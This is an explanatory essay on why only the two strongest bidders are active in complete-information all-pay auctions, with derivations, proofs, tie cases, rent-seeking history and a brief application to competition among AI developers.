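# Why only the strongest two bidders compete in all-pay auctions with unequal bidders

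## The all-pay auction and the question of who takes part

In an all-pay auction, every bidder pays its own bid, but only the highest bidder gets the prize. Economists use it mainly to study contests in which effort can't be recovered, such as lobbying for a government favour, political campaigns, research races between firms, and competition for a promotion. Fewer contestants may be competing than appears from outside, because a contestant who expects to lose may do better to spend nothing. When bidders differ in strength and know one another's strength, the standard result is that only the two strongest ever spend anything.

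Baye, Kovenock and de Vries (1990), in *The All-Pay Auction with Complete Information*, explain the rules using the example of an auction for a dollar bill. Each bidder puts some money in an envelope. The seller keeps all the money and gives the dollar to whoever put in the most. A bidder who puts in 40 cents when a rival puts in 50 loses the 40 cents.

The published version of that work, Baye, Kovenock and de Vries (1996), *The all-pay auction with complete information*, has the payoffs in general form. A bidder who values the prize at v and bids x receives

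- v − x if x is higher than every other bid;
- v/m − x, on average, if x ties for highest with m − 1 other bids, since a random draw then picks the winner;
- −x if any other bid is higher.

The last line is where the all-pay auction differs from an ordinary sealed-bid auction, in which a loser pays nothing and ends up with 0. Suppose two people each value a prize at 100 and bid 60 and 50. In both auctions, the first bidder wins and gains 40. The second bidder loses nothing in the ordinary auction but loses 50 in the all-pay auction, where the seller collects 110 for a prize worth 100.

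Because losers pay their bids in an all-pay auction, a weak bidder must consider whether to take part at all. It has little reason to stay out of an ordinary auction, where losers pay nothing and a bid below its valuation can only help. In an all-pay auction, a bid of 10 for a prize worth 100 makes sense only if it wins at least one time in ten. "Complete information", in the title, means that all the bidders know all the valuations, so a weak bidder knows how weak it is.

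### Valuation as a measure of strength

Contestants usually differ in how easily they can compete as well as in how much they want the prize. For example, one firm may have better engineers than its rivals, or one lobbyist may have an old friend in the ministry. Baye and colleagues combine both kinds of difference into a single number. Suppose the prize is worth W to a bidder and each unit of effort costs it c. With effort x, the bidder gets W − cx if it wins and −cx if it loses. Dividing both payoffs by c gives W/c − x and −x. Dividing by a positive constant doesn't change which option the bidder prefers, even when the options are gambles, so the bidder behaves exactly like one that pays 1 per unit of effort and values the prize at W/c. This quotient is the bidder's valuation, v.

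Suppose two firms are racing for a patent worth 100 to each. The first spends 1 per unit of research, and the second, which is less efficient, spends 2. Dividing the patent's value by these unit costs gives valuations of 100 and 50, although both firms want the patent equally. This method requires a constant unit cost, because a firm whose second hundred researchers cost more than its first hundred has no single c to divide by. Bids are measured in units of research, so when the second firm bids 30, it spends 60. By convention, bidders are numbered from highest valuation to lowest, so bidder 1, with valuation v1, is the strongest.

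### Why nobody can settle on a fixed bid

A bidder's best bid depends on what the others bid, so economists look for an equilibrium, which is a set of strategies, one for each bidder, such that no bidder can gain by changing only its own. In an all-pay auction, no set of fixed bids is an equilibrium, as the case of two bidders shows.

Suppose two bidders value the prize at 100 and 60. Whatever pair of bids they make, at least one of them would do better by changing its bid. If they make different positive bids, say 30 and 20, the lower bidder pays 20 and loses, so it would rather bid zero. If only one bids zero, the other could still win with a smaller bid, such as 1 instead of 30. If they make equal positive bids, a coin toss decides the winner. Either bidder could then win for certain by adding a penny or, if the bid exceeds what the prize is worth to it, save money by dropping to zero.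 If both bid zero, either could win the prize by bidding a penny.

The stronger bidder can guarantee itself a gain of 40 by bidding 60, which its rival cannot profitably top. But a rival who expected this would bid zero, and the stronger bidder would then have spent 60 when a penny would have won. Hillman and Samet (1987), in *Dissipation of contestable rents by small numbers of contenders*, go through the same steps for any number of equally strong bidders, and they mention that the difficulty had led to conjectures that these contests have no equilibrium.

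All-pay auctions do have an equilibrium if bidders can use mixed strategies, which means choosing a bid at random from a probability distribution. When two bidders both value the prize at 100, the equilibrium of Hillman and Samet has each of them draw a bid from 0 to 100, with every amount equally likely. A bid of 30 then wins 30% of the time, so its expected payoff is 0.3 × 100 − 30 = 0. The expected payoff of a bid of 70 is 0.7 × 100 − 70, which is also 0, and any bid above 100 is sure to lose money. No bid has a positive expected payoff, so neither bidder has a reason to change. More generally, mixed strategies form an equilibrium if all the bids each bidder uses have the same expected payoff and no other bid would give that bidder more. The model can describe a firm that doesn't literally choose at random, as long as its rivals cannot predict its bid.

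When a strategy spreads bids evenly from 0 to 100, each exact bid has zero probability. A strategy can also give one exact bid a positive probability, called an atom. In equilibrium, there are no atoms at positive bids. If a bidder chose exactly 40 one time in ten, a rival considering 39.99 could bid two pennies more and add a tenth to their chance of winning. Rivals would therefore avoid bids just below 40, and the first bidder could then bid slightly less than 40 without reducing their own chance of winning.

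An atom at zero is possible, however, because a bidder who bids zero and loses has lost nothing. Hillman and Samet show that a minimum outlay can produce one. If two equal bidders compete for a prize of 100 and the smallest positive bid allowed is 10, each bids zero one time in ten and otherwise randomises over bids from 10 to 100.

A bidder is active if it bids more than zero with positive probability in equilibrium. A bidder that bids zero nine times in ten is still active, and the others must take into account the chance that it bids more. An inactive bidder bids zero with certainty, even though the rules allow it to bid more.

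### From rent-seeking to the two-bidder result

The question of who takes part grew out of an argument about waste. In the 1950s and 1960s, economists tried to measure what monopolies and tariffs cost society, and their estimates were embarrassingly small. Tullock opened *The Welfare Costs of Tariffs, Monopolies, and Theft* (1967, reprinted 2008) with this problem and quoted Robert Mundell's worry that someone would conclude that "economics has ceased to be important".

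*Rent Seeking* (Hillman and Long, 2017) explains Tullock's answer. Textbooks treated a monopolist's profit as a transfer from customers to owners that did not make society poorer. Tullock pointed out that people will spend real resources to obtain such a profit, and that the monopolist will spend further resources defending it. Similarly, stolen money only changes hands, but the hours thieves spend planning are lost to productive use, including the hours of thieves who never get the money. A rent is a privileged gain that a competitive market would not provide, and in 1974 Anne Krueger named the contest for it rent-seeking.

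Tullock, Krueger and Richard Posner at first assumed that contestants together spend the whole value of the rent. This was convenient because lobbyists do not publish accounts, and the assumption let economists estimate the waste from the size of the rent alone. The usual justification was that competition for the prize was open. Hillman and Samet noted that this may not hold, because connections, inside knowledge or incumbency may restrict a contest to a handful of participants.

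Their paper removed the dependence on the number of bidders. They modelled lobbying as an all-pay auction among equal bidders, unlike Tullock's later model, where spending more only raises the chance of winning. With n bidders who all value the prize at V, each bids at or below x with probability (x/V)^(1/(n − 1)). With more rivals, each bidder is more likely to bid low. Each spends V/n on average, so total spending averages V for any number of bidders. Hillman and Samet also found that total spending averages less than V if bidders dislike risk or face a minimum outlay. In some equilibria, some bidders bid zero while at least two others compete, but when all bidders are equal, nothing in the model determines which ones compete.

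Real lobbying did not look like this. Hillman and Long report that Tullock came to remark that he saw far less rent-seeking than the size of the available rents would suggest. In *Politically Contestable Rents and Transfers*, Hillman and Riley (1989) set out to explain both why few contenders actively compete for political influence and why they spend little relative to what is at stake. They dropped the assumption that contenders value the prize equally. When valuations differ, contenders with low valuations hold back.

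If v1 is greater than v2 and v2 is greater than v3, the all-pay auction has exactly one equilibrium, in which only bidders 1 and 2 are active, however many others are free to bid. Baye and colleagues proved this two-bidder result rigorously in their 1990 paper. The two active bidders together spend less, on average, than the second-highest valuation. For example, if the prize is worth 100 to the strongest bidder and 20 to the next, their combined spending averages less than 20.

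This explains both of the facts that Hillman and Riley began with, but the second, low spending, has other possible explanations. Tullock offered two: voters and the press force politicians to hand out favours by roundabout and inefficient means, and many rents go to whole groups, whose members would each rather let the others pay. Ansolabehere, de Figueiredo and Snyder, in *Why is There so Little Money in U.S. Politics?*, discuss a simpler possibility, that a campaign contribution buys little influence over what legislators decide. If so, contributors spend little because they can get little in return, and no theory of strong and weak bidders is needed. Low spending is therefore weak evidence for the two-bidder result. A more distinctive prediction of the result is that the third-strongest contender stays out altogether, even if it is nearly as strong as the second.

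Economists still build on the result. In *Entry and disclosure in group contests* (2025), for example, each group puts forward its strongest member, and once all valuations are public, only the two leaders with the highest valuations compete while the other groups drop out. Some writers on politics took "two-ness" to be a general property of political contests. Baye and colleagues objected that it holds only when two contenders value the prize more than all the others do. Other premises of the theorem are that there is a single prize, the highest bid is certain to win it, and no loser cares which rival wins.

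### Why the question arises for AI

Research races were among the first uses of the all-pay auction, and the race to build advanced AI has many entrants. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), which draws on a hand-picked dataset kept by the research group Epoch AI, lists twenty organisations with at least one notable model in 2025. OpenAI had 19, Google 12, Alibaba 11, Anthropic 7 and xAI 5, while the university laboratories at the bottom of the list had one each. The United States produced 50 notable models, China 30 and South Korea 5, while Canada, France, Hong Kong and the United Kingdom produced one each.

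Analysts often treat the AI race as having two contestants. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that push a dangerous technology forward until they choose to stop. A footnote adds that the players might also be states, such as the United States and China. They assume the number of firms rather than derive it, and note that one of their main arguments extends to more firms. The essays in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Perry World House and RAND, 2025) also concentrate on competition between the United States and China to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. If the two-bidder result applied to AI, it would give analysts a reason to focus on two contestants, specifically the strongest two.

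A regulator who counts twenty contestants when only two matter could misjudge the effect of a policy. In Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn's model of the race to AGI (*The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, 2026), firms expect to gain from achieving AGI when the market is below a critical size. Above that size, they race even though achieving AGI has negative expected value for them. Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but whether it raises or lowers the risk of catastrophe, given that AGI arrives, depends on whether the market is above or below the critical size.

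Taken literally, though, the result already conflicts with the evidence from AI. Training a notable model costs money whether or not the developer wins anything, so all twenty organisations on the Stanford list have made positive bids, while the theorem allows only two. Perhaps the other eighteen are competing for something smaller than the top prize, or are spending more than they should. Otherwise, at least one of the theorem's premises is false for AI.

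## Why the third bidder stays out

Suppose three bidders value a prize at 10, 8 and 6. In the only equilibrium, bidder 1 bids a random amount between 0 and 8, with every amount equally likely. Bidder 2 bids zero one time in five and otherwise bids as bidder 1 does. Bidder 3 always bids zero.

Bidder 3 stays out because bidder 1 bids in a way that makes bidder 2 just break even on average with any bid up to 8. With the same bid, bidder 3 would have the same chance of beating bidder 1, but the prize is worth only 6 to it, so it would lose money on average. It would also have to beat bidder 2, which lowers its chance of winning. The same reasoning works for any valuations with v1 above v2 and v2 above v3, however many weaker bidders come after the third.

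### How bidders 1 and 2 bid

Let G1(x) be the probability that bidder 1 bids x or less, and G2(x) the corresponding probability for bidder 2. Bidder 2 never bids more than v2, because it would lose money even if it won. Bidder 1 therefore has no need to bid more than v2 either. Suppose for now that both use the whole range from 0 to v2, that bidder 1 never bids exactly zero, and that nobody else bids. G1 and G2 then follow from the fact that every bid a bidder uses must give it the same expected payoff.

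When bidder 2 bids x, it pays x for certain and wins the prize if bidder 1 has bid less, so its expected payoff is v2·G1(x) − x. As x shrinks towards zero, the cost and the chance of winning both vanish, and the payoff goes to 0. It must then be 0 at every other bid too. Solving v2·G1(x) − x = 0 gives

G1(x) = x/v2.

Bidder 1's expected payoff from a bid of x is v1·G2(x) − x. If it bids v2, it wins for certain and earns v1 − v2, so its other bids must also earn v1 − v2. Solving v1·G2(x) − x = v1 − v2 gives

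G2(x) = (v1 − v2 + x)/v1.

Baye and colleagues (1996) give these two formulas in a theorem they credit to Hillman and Riley. G1 rises in a straight line from 0 to 1, so bidder 1 is equally likely to bid any amount up to v2. G2 is also a straight line, but it starts at (v1 − v2)/v1, which is bidder 2's atom at zero. With valuations of 10 and 8, the atom is 2/10, so bidder 2 bids zero a fifth of the time.

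In the table below, each bidder in turn tries four different bids while the other two keep to their equilibrium strategies.

| Bid | Bidder 1's chance of winning | Bidder 1's payoff | Bidder 2's chance of winning | Bidder 2's payoff | Bidder 3's chance of winning | Bidder 3's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.40 | 2 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.10 | −1.4 |
| 4 | 0.60 | 2 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.30 | −2.2 |
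| 6 | 0.80 | 2 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.60 | −2.4 |
| 8 | 1.00 | 2 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 | −2.0 |

Bidders 1 and 2 gain nothing by favouring one of these bids over another. Bids above 8 are worse for both, since they cost more and a bid of 8 already always wins. Bidder 1 would also do worse by bidding exactly zero. It could then win only when bidder 2 also bid zero, and it would be in a three-way tie with bidders 2 and 3, which it could have won outright by bidding a penny. Its expected payoff would be about 0.67.

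Bidder 1's strategy does not depend on its own valuation. If the prize became worth 100 to bidder 1 instead of 10, bidder 1 would still spread its bids evenly between 0 and 8, but bidder 2 would now bid zero 92% of the time. Bidder 1's bids have to leave bidder 2 indifferent, and how often bidder 2 must win to break even on a given bid depends only on v2. A higher v1 makes winning worth more to bidder 1, so bidder 2 has to bid above zero less often to keep bidder 1 indifferent between high and low bids.

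### What bidder 3 would earn

To win with a bid of x, bidder 3 has to beat both of the others. They choose their bids independently, so its chance of winning is G1(x)·G2(x), and its expected payoff is

v3·(x/v2)·G2(x) − x.

G2(x) is a probability, so it is at most 1, and bidder 3's payoff is at most x(v3/v2 − 1). Since v3 is less than v2, this is negative for every positive bid, so bidder 3 does better by bidding zero, which costs nothing.

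The upper limit x(v3/v2 − 1) is what bidder 3 would earn on average from bidding x if it knew that bidder 2 would bid zero. Even then, bidding 6 would lose it 1.5 on average, because it would have to win every time to break even but would beat bidder 1 only three times in four. Having to beat bidder 2 as well cuts its chance of winning from 0.75 to 0.6 and raises the average loss to 2.4.

Bidder 3 would lose money on average even with small bids. A bid of 0.1 would have to win one time in 60 to break even, but it wins only about one time in 380, because bidder 2 must bid zero or close to it and bidder 1 must also bid very low. Bidder 2 breaks even with the same bid, which has to win one time in 80 and does so exactly.

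### What the two active bidders spend

Bidder 1's bids average v2/2, the middle of its range. Bidder 2's bids also average v2/2 when it bids at all, which happens with probability v2/v1. Total spending therefore averages

v2/2 + v2²/(2v1),

as Baye and colleagues found in their 1990 paper. With valuations of 10 and 8, the mean bids are 4 and 3.2, which makes 7.2 in all.

When bidder 2 bids, it draws from the same range as bidder 1 and so wins half the time. It bids four times in five, so its overall chance of winning is 0.4 and bidder 1's is 0.6. Bidder 1 then expects a payoff of 0.6 × 10 − 4 = 2, and bidder 2 expects 0.4 × 8 − 3.2 = 0.

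The formula also shows how much lower combined spending is in a lopsided contest. When the prize is worth 100 to the strongest bidder and 20 to the next, combined spending averages 12. As v1 grows further, spending falls towards 10, half of the second-highest valuation. All of the fall comes from bidder 2, since bidder 1's average bid stays at 10.

The weaker of the two active bidders sometimes bids nothing. With valuations of 10 and 8, bidder 1 is the only one to bid in a fifth of all auctions. With valuations of 100 and 20, this happens in four auctions out of five. Bidder 1 still pays its full bid on these occasions, because it has to bid before it can find out whether bidder 2 has bid. Someone who watched many such auctions would see one or two positive bids in each, but never three. Regular bids from the third-strongest contender would be evidence against the theorem, but a long run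 of auctions with a lone bidder would not.

Siegel (2008), in *All-Pay Contests*, showed how to find bidders' expected payoffs without working out their strategies. He defines a bidder's reach as the highest score it could choose without loss if it were sure to win. In this auction, a score is a bid, and a bidder's reach is its valuation. With one prize, each bidder's expected payoff is what it would gain by winning for certain at the second-highest reach, or 0 if that would be a loss. For valuations of 10, 8 and 6, winning with a bid of 8 would bring 2, 0 and −2, so the expected payoffs are 2, 0 and 0.

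Siegel's method also shows that bidder 3 stays out even when losers pay only part of their bids. Suppose losers get half their money back. A losing bid of 4 now costs bidder 2 only 2, so bidder 2 can break even on that bid by winning one time in three instead of one time in two. Bidder 1 therefore bids higher, and the expected payoffs are again 2, 0 and 0. Bidder 3 still stays out because it gets the same refund as bidder 2 and has at best the same odds, but has less to win. Siegel's theorems give the same result for any refund short of the full bid. With a full refund, the contest becomes an ordinary sealed-bid auction.

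### Why there is no other equilibrium

When v1 is above v2 and v2 is above v3, the auction has only one equilibrium, so there is no other in which bidder 3 joins in. When all bidders are equally strong, several equilibria exist, with different numbers of active bidders. Baye and colleagues gave the full proof of uniqueness in 1990, and in 1996 they published a closely parallel proof for the case in which several bidders tie for second place. Gale and Stegeman (1994), in *Exclusion in All-Pay Auctions*, trace the uniqueness argument to a lemma of Hillman and Riley.

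The proof starts from an arbitrary equilibrium, in which any number of bidders may be active, and derives the properties it must have. Valuations of 10, 8 and 6 make the steps easier to follow, but the proof doesn't depend on these particular numbers.

Nobody bids more than 8. Bidders 2 and 3 would lose money by doing so, and bidder 1 could win for certain by bidding a penny above 8. Bidder 1's expected profit must therefore be at least 2, minus the penny.

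Every bidder sometimes bids zero or close to it. If one bidder never bid less than 3, its rivals would not bid between 0 and 3, because such a bid costs money and cannot win. That bidder could then cut its lowest bids to almost zero and win just as often. If several bidders shared a lowest bid of 3, at least one of them would be paying 3 for practically no chance of winning, and would do better bidding zero.

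**All bidders except bidder 1 expect to earn nothing.** Bidder 1 sometimes bids almost zero, and those bids must earn it at least 2 on average, like its other bids. To do so, they must win at least one time in five, so all the rivals must bid zero at the same time at least that often. Each rival therefore bids exactly zero with positive probability. Bidder 1 cannot do this too, because any bidder could then add a penny and win all the ties at zero. So bidder 1 always bids more than zero, and a rival that bids zero always loses and earns 0. Since all the bids a rival uses must earn the same on average, each rival expects 0 overall.

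**The highest bids reach 8.** If nobody bid more than 7, bidder 2 could bid 7.01, win for certain and gain 0.99. But bidder 2 expects 0 in equilibrium, so no bid can earn it more than that. The same argument rules out any maximum below 8, so somebody must bid up to 8. Bidder 3 won't, because the prize is worth only 6 to it. If only one of the other two bid that high, it could win just as surely with a lower bid. So bidders 1 and 2 both bid up to 8, and bidder 1 expects exactly 2.

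For the reason given earlier, no bidder places positive probability on any single bid above zero. Positive bids therefore tie with probability zero, and a bidder's chance of winning with a positive bid x is the chance that all the others bid less than x.

Bidder 3 never bids. Suppose it did, and its highest bid was 5. Bidder 3 expects 0 from every bid it uses, so a bid of 5 must win at least five times in six. That bid has to beat both bidder 1 and bidder 2, but if bidder 2 bids 5, it has to beat only bidder 1, because bidder 3 never bids higher. Bidder 2 would therefore also win at least five times in six. The prize is worth 8 to bidder 2, so it would expect at least 8 × 5/6 − 5, or about 1.67. This contradicts the earlier finding that bidder 2 cannot expect more than 0.

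In the general case, let s be the highest bid that bidder 3 makes. Bidder 3 breaks even there, so v3·G1(s)·G2(s) = s. Bidder 2 would earn v2·G1(s) − s from the same bid. Since v2 is greater than v3 and G2(s) is at most 1, this payoff is positive, which is impossible. With more than three bidders, the same argument rules out whichever of the weaker bidders bids highest, and therefore all of them.

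The proof uses bidder 3's highest bid to compare bidder 2's and bidder 3's chances of winning because the comparison could fail at a lower bid. Both would have to beat bidder 1 and each other, so bidder 3 would have the better chance at a lower bid if bidder 2 was more likely than bidder 3 to bid below it. This can't happen at bidder 3's highest bid, because bidder 3 never bids above it.

The last step also depends on bidder 3 being weaker than bidder 2 at every level of effort. If one contestant is better at small efforts and the other at large ones, their cost curves may cross, and the contradiction may not arise. The proof also fails if bidders 2 and 3 tie for second place. If the prize were worth 8 to bidder 3 as well, bidder 3 could bid up to 8, where either of them would be certain to win and bidder 2 would have no advantage.

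With bidder 3 out, bidders 1 and 2 must use the whole range from 0 to 8. If bidder 1 never bid between 3 and 4, bidder 2 would not bid there either, since a bid of 3.50 would win no more often than a bid of 3. Whoever bid 4 could then save almost 1 by bidding just over 3, so the range can have no gaps. Each bidder must therefore be indifferent among all the bids in the range, and only the formulas for G1 and G2 make both bidders indifferent.

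### Why bidder 2 bids at all

Bidder 2 spends 3.2 on average and bidder 3 spends nothing, even though both have an expected profit of zero.

Bidders 2 and 3 both have an expected payoff of zero, but for different reasons. Bidder 2 wins the prize 40% of the time, and its winnings are worth, on average, exactly what it pays, so it does equally well by bidding or staying out. Bidder 3 stays out because any bid would lose money on average. Siegel notes that in his wider class of contests, too, a contestant with an expected payoff of zero may still win quite often.

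Bidder 2 is indifferent, so it would lose nothing by staying out altogether. But if it were certain to stay out, bidder 1 would bid only a penny, and bidder 2 would want to come back in. Bidder 2 also couldn't bid above zero every time. If it drew its bids evenly from 0 to 8, bidder 1 would win with a bid of x only x times in eight. Bidder 1's expected payoff would be 10x/8 − x, or x/4, so it would always bid 8, and bidder 2 would pay its bids without winning. Neither bidder wants to change only if bidder 2 bids zero exactly a fifth of the time.

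This leaves a gap in the theory as an account of real behaviour. Bidder 2 has no reason to choose these probabilities, since all of its bids earn the same. Equilibrium identifies the only pattern of bidding in which no bidder could gain by changing its bids, but it does not explain how a bidder would come to adopt it. Baye and colleagues thought it unclear how even rational players should play when there are many equilibria, "let alone how real-life players do play the game". Having only one equilibrium solves part of that problem, because the bidders don't have to guess which equilibrium the others have in mind. Whether people actually randomise in this way has to be tested by experiment.

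Bidder 3's case is simpler because its strategy doesn't have to keep another bidder indifferent among bids. If the other two bid as the theory predicts, bidder 3 does strictly better by staying out than by making any positive bid.

Bidder 3 cannot take the place of either stronger bidder. If only bidders 1 and 3 competed, they would have no reason to bid above 6. Bidder 2 would then enter, because it could bid just over 6, win for certain and gain almost 2. Likewise, if only bidders 2 and 3 competed, bidder 1 would enter, because it could bid just over 6 and gain almost 4.

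### Whether bidder 3 affects the others

In the all-pay auction, the possibility of bidder 3 bidding has no effect on the other two bidders. This differs from a market, where a firm sometimes holds its prices down because a competitor might enter. Bidder 3's valuation, v3, appears nowhere in the strategies, the payoffs or the total spending. Bidders 1 and 2 would bid in exactly the same way if bidder 3 valued the prize at nothing or did not exist. The bids that bidder 1 makes against bidder 2 are already more than enough to deter someone weaker.

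Siegel points out that adding a contestant whose reach is below the second-highest reach also leaves everyone else's expected payoff unchanged. In this auction, ten new bidders who value the prize at 7 would not change anyone's expected payoff. But a single newcomer who values it at 9 would replace bidder 2, who would drop out, and bidder 1's expected payoff would fall from 2 to 1.

Bidder 3 matters once a stronger bidder is excluded. In *Rigging the lobbying process*, Baye, Kovenock and de Vries (1993) found that a politician who wants to collect as much as possible from lobbyists may do best to exclude the one who values the favour most. Suppose the valuations are 100, 8 and 6. With all three admitted, total spending averages only 4.32, because bidder 2 rarely bids. If the politician bars bidder 1, the other two spend 5.25 on average. Gale and Stegeman attribute the gain to more intense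 rivalry once a much stronger contestant leaves. But if the valuations are 10, 8 and 6, barring bidder 1 reduces average spending from 7.2 to 5.25.

Gale and Stegeman propose a handicap as a better way to collect money. The politician announces that bidder 1 will win only if it beats every other bid by a fixed margin, which must be smaller than v1 − v2. Bidder 1 responds by adding the margin to each of its bids, and the others bid exactly as before. With valuations of 10 and 8 and a margin of just under 2, the handicap takes away almost all of bidder 1's profit. The politician collects almost 9.2 on average, which is nearly the average value of the prize to whoever wins it (0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 8 = 9.2). Bidder 3 still bids zero because, once the margin is subtracted, bidder 1's bids are spread evenly between 0 and 8 as before, so bidder 3 faces the same odds.

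Raising v3 has no effect on the contest until bidder 3 becomes the second-strongest bidder. As v3 rises from 6 to 7.99, bidder 3 still bids zero, and the other two still spend 7.2 between them. If v3 then rises to 8.01, bidder 3 takes second place and wins about 40% of the time, while the bidder it displaced always bids zero.

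## Ties and near ties for second place

If bidder 3's valuation is 8, the same as bidder 2's, the two-bidder result no longer applies. Bidder 3 may still stay out, but there are also equilibria in which it bids. Baye and colleagues (1996) worked out every equilibrium of the tied cases, proving one theorem for ties at the top and another for a single leader with several equal followers.

A tie between the two strongest bidders doesn't change the result, as long as the third bidder's valuation is lower. With valuations of 8, 8 and 6, there is still only one equilibrium, and bidder 3 stays out.

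### Three or more equal bidders

The first theorem concerns bidders who tie for the highest valuation, v. Anyone with a lower valuation always bids zero. If three or more bidders tie, there is one equilibrium in which they all use the same strategy, and a continuum in which their strategies differ. In every equilibrium, at least two of the tied bidders draw their bids from the whole range from 0 to v. Each of the others has its own threshold b and bids either zero or at least b. Any value of b from 0 to v gives an equilibrium.

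Suppose three bidders each value the prize at 1, and bidder 3's b is 1/4. Bidder 3 bids zero half the time and otherwise bids between 1/4 and 1. For any x in that range, each of the three bids x or less with probability √x. A bid of x therefore beats both rivals with probability √x · √x = x, so its expected winnings equal the bid.

Below 1/4, only bidders 1 and 2 make positive bids, and each bids x or less with probability 2x. If bidder 1 bids 0.1, it beats bidder 2 one time in five and bidder 3 one time in two, so it wins one time in ten and breaks even. If bidder 3 bid 0.1, it would beat each rival only one time in five. It would win one time in 25 and lose 0.06 on average, so it avoids small positive bids.

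Varying b takes bidder 3 from full participation to none:

| b | How often bidder 3 bids zero | Bidder 3's average bid | Average bid of each of the others | Total spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | never | 0.333 | 0.333 | 1 |
| 1/4 | half the time | 0.292 | 0.354 | 1 |
| 1 | always | 0 | 0.500 | 1 |

Total spending is the same in all these equilibria. Every bidder expects a payoff of zero, so together they must pay, on average, exactly what the prize is worth.

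Hillman and Samet found the kinds of equilibrium in the first and last rows and claimed that there were no others. The middle row is a counterexample. Baye and colleagues also corrected Hillman and Riley's claim that at most one active bidder can bid zero with positive probability. With four equal bidders, two active bidders can both do so.

### One leader and several equal followers

In the second theorem, bidder 1 has the highest valuation, v1, and two or more bidders tie for second place at v2. Bidder 1 still randomizes over the whole range from 0 to v2, and everyone's expected payoff is the same as in the two-bidder result. But anywhere from one to all of the tied bidders can be active alongside bidder 1. At least one of them randomizes over the whole range. For each of the others, b, the level below which the bidder makes no positive bids, can again be anything from 0 to v2.

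The number of active followers can vary because bidder 1 cares only about the highest bid against it. To keep bidder 1 indifferent among its bids, the probability that all the followers bid x or less must equal G2(x) = (v1 − v2 + x)/v1, from the two-bidder result. Either one follower or several together can produce this probability.

Suppose three bidders value the prize at 2, 1 and 1. In one equilibrium, bidder 3 stays out and bidder 2 bids zero half the time. Bidder 1 spends 1/2 on average and bidder 2 spends 1/4, for a total of 3/4. In another equilibrium, bidders 2 and 3 use the same strategy, and each bids x or less with probability √((1 + x)/2). Each bids zero about 71% of the time, and both bid zero half the time. Bidder 1 spends about 0.448 on average and bidders 2 and 3 spend about 0.138 each, for a total of 5/3 − 2√2/3, or about 0.724.

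The 1990 version of the paper by Baye and colleagues includes an intermediate case in which b is 1/2 for one follower. That follower bids zero 87% of the time, and total spending is about 0.728.

The third active bidder slightly lowers total spending. Bidder 2 now has to beat bidder 3 as well as bidder 1, so it can break even only if bidder 1 bids less. Bidder 1 cuts its average bid by 0.052, while the followers together add only 0.026. The theorem shows that, for any valuations of this kind, total spending is highest when one follower is active and lowest when all the tied followers use the same strategy.

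The followers also have to coordinate on an equilibrium, and the model includes no way for them to do so. With valuations of 2, 1 and 1, only bidder 2 challenges the leader in one equilibrium, and only bidder 3 does in another. If each follower bids as though the other were staying out, each loses about 0.04 on average.

Baye and colleagues apply the theorem to firms that lobby for the right to run a public utility as a monopoly, against a consumer group that wants prices held to marginal cost. Every firm would earn the same monopoly profit, T, so their valuations tie. The consumer group values winning at T plus H, where H is the further loss monopoly pricing imposes on society. If T and H both equal 1 and there are two firms, the valuations are 2, 1 and 1.

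An official who pockets the lobbying money does best when only one firm lobbies. If part of that money is a transfer rather than waste, society also does better with one firm, because the consumer group wins 75% of the time instead of 72%. If all of it is waste, society's expected loss is T in every equilibrium.

### The dispute over two-ness

Ties for second place mattered to the existing literature because economists often model an incumbent who faces several identical challengers. Hillman used such a tie in a 1988 book on protectionism and concluded that only two contestants would take part. Baye and colleagues call this an error because, besides an equilibrium with two active bidders, there are others with more. Hillman and Riley avoided the error by explicitly ruling out a tie between the second and third contenders.

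In their 1989 book on how special interests shape trade protection, *Black Hole Tariffs and Endogenous Policy Theory*, Magee, Brock and Young had gone further and described two-ness as a general property of political contests. Baye and colleagues replied that two-ness is "an assumption rather than a property" in all-pay contests with unequal valuations. They suggested that this might be why an incumbent president typically faces more than two challengers.

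The mathematical point is right, since one equilibrium with three active bidders refutes a general claim about all-pay auctions. It is less conclusive about politics, because Magee and colleagues used a model of probabilistic voting, and a theorem about all-pay auctions cannot show that they were wrong about their own model. The explanation of presidential campaigns is also weak as it stands, because it requires challengers of exactly equal strength. Real challengers are at best nearly equal, and in theory near equality has quite different consequences.

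### Near ties

With valuations of 10, 8 and 7.9, the two-bidder result applies again, and bidder 3 stays out. The usual defence of this result is that exact ties are rare and any gap between second and third place, however small, restores the single equilibrium. Amann and Leininger (1996), in *Asymmetric All-Pay Auctions*, describe the equilibrium with many bidders as "generically unique". Valuations drawn at random from a continuous range have zero chance of an exact tie.

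Valuations do not always arise that way. The firms in the utility example tie because they all seek the same monopoly profit and have the same lobbying costs. In practice no two firms have exactly the same costs, but the gap between them may be tiny, and it is unclear how much a gap that small can explain.

If bidders 1 and 2 follow their equilibrium strategies, bidder 3 wins about 98% of the time with a bid of 7.9, and its expected loss is about 0.18. With a bid of 8, it would win for certain and lose only 0.1, little more than 1% of the prize's value to bidder 3. Laboratory subjects make much larger mistakes, so a bidder could easily make one of that size. A bidder could also accept the loss for some small benefit outside the model, such as publicity.

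Bidder 3 would lose more with other bids; a bid of 4, for example, would lose 1.63 on average. Almost none of this loss comes from the gap in valuations, since a bidder 3 who valued the prize at exactly 8 would still lose 1.6. A middling bid loses money because two rivals are already competing for the prize. So if the other two bid as the theory predicts, bidder 3 has good reason to avoid most bids, even in a near tie.

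The prediction that bidder 3 stays out is weak when its valuation is close to bidder 2's, because it loses little by bidding. Suppose all three bid as they would in the symmetric equilibrium for valuations of 10, 8 and 8, but bidder 3's valuation is really 7.9. Bidders 1 and 2 have no reason to change, because each is still indifferent among its bids. Bidder 3 bids more than zero about 55% of the time and spends 1.93 on average. It would gain only 0.024 on average by dropping out, about 0.3% of the value of the prize. The theorem rules out this pattern because the gain is positive, but a real bidder might need thousands of auctions to notice it.

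More generally, a bidder 3 in this three-way pattern loses, on average, a fraction 1 − v3/v2 of its bid. The fraction is 1/80 with a valuation of 7.9 and 1/4 with a valuation of 6. In the second case the average loss is 0.48, which is much harder to overlook. The prediction that the third bidder stays out is therefore more trustworthy when the gap between the second and third valuations is wider, even though the theorem applies equally to gaps of any size.

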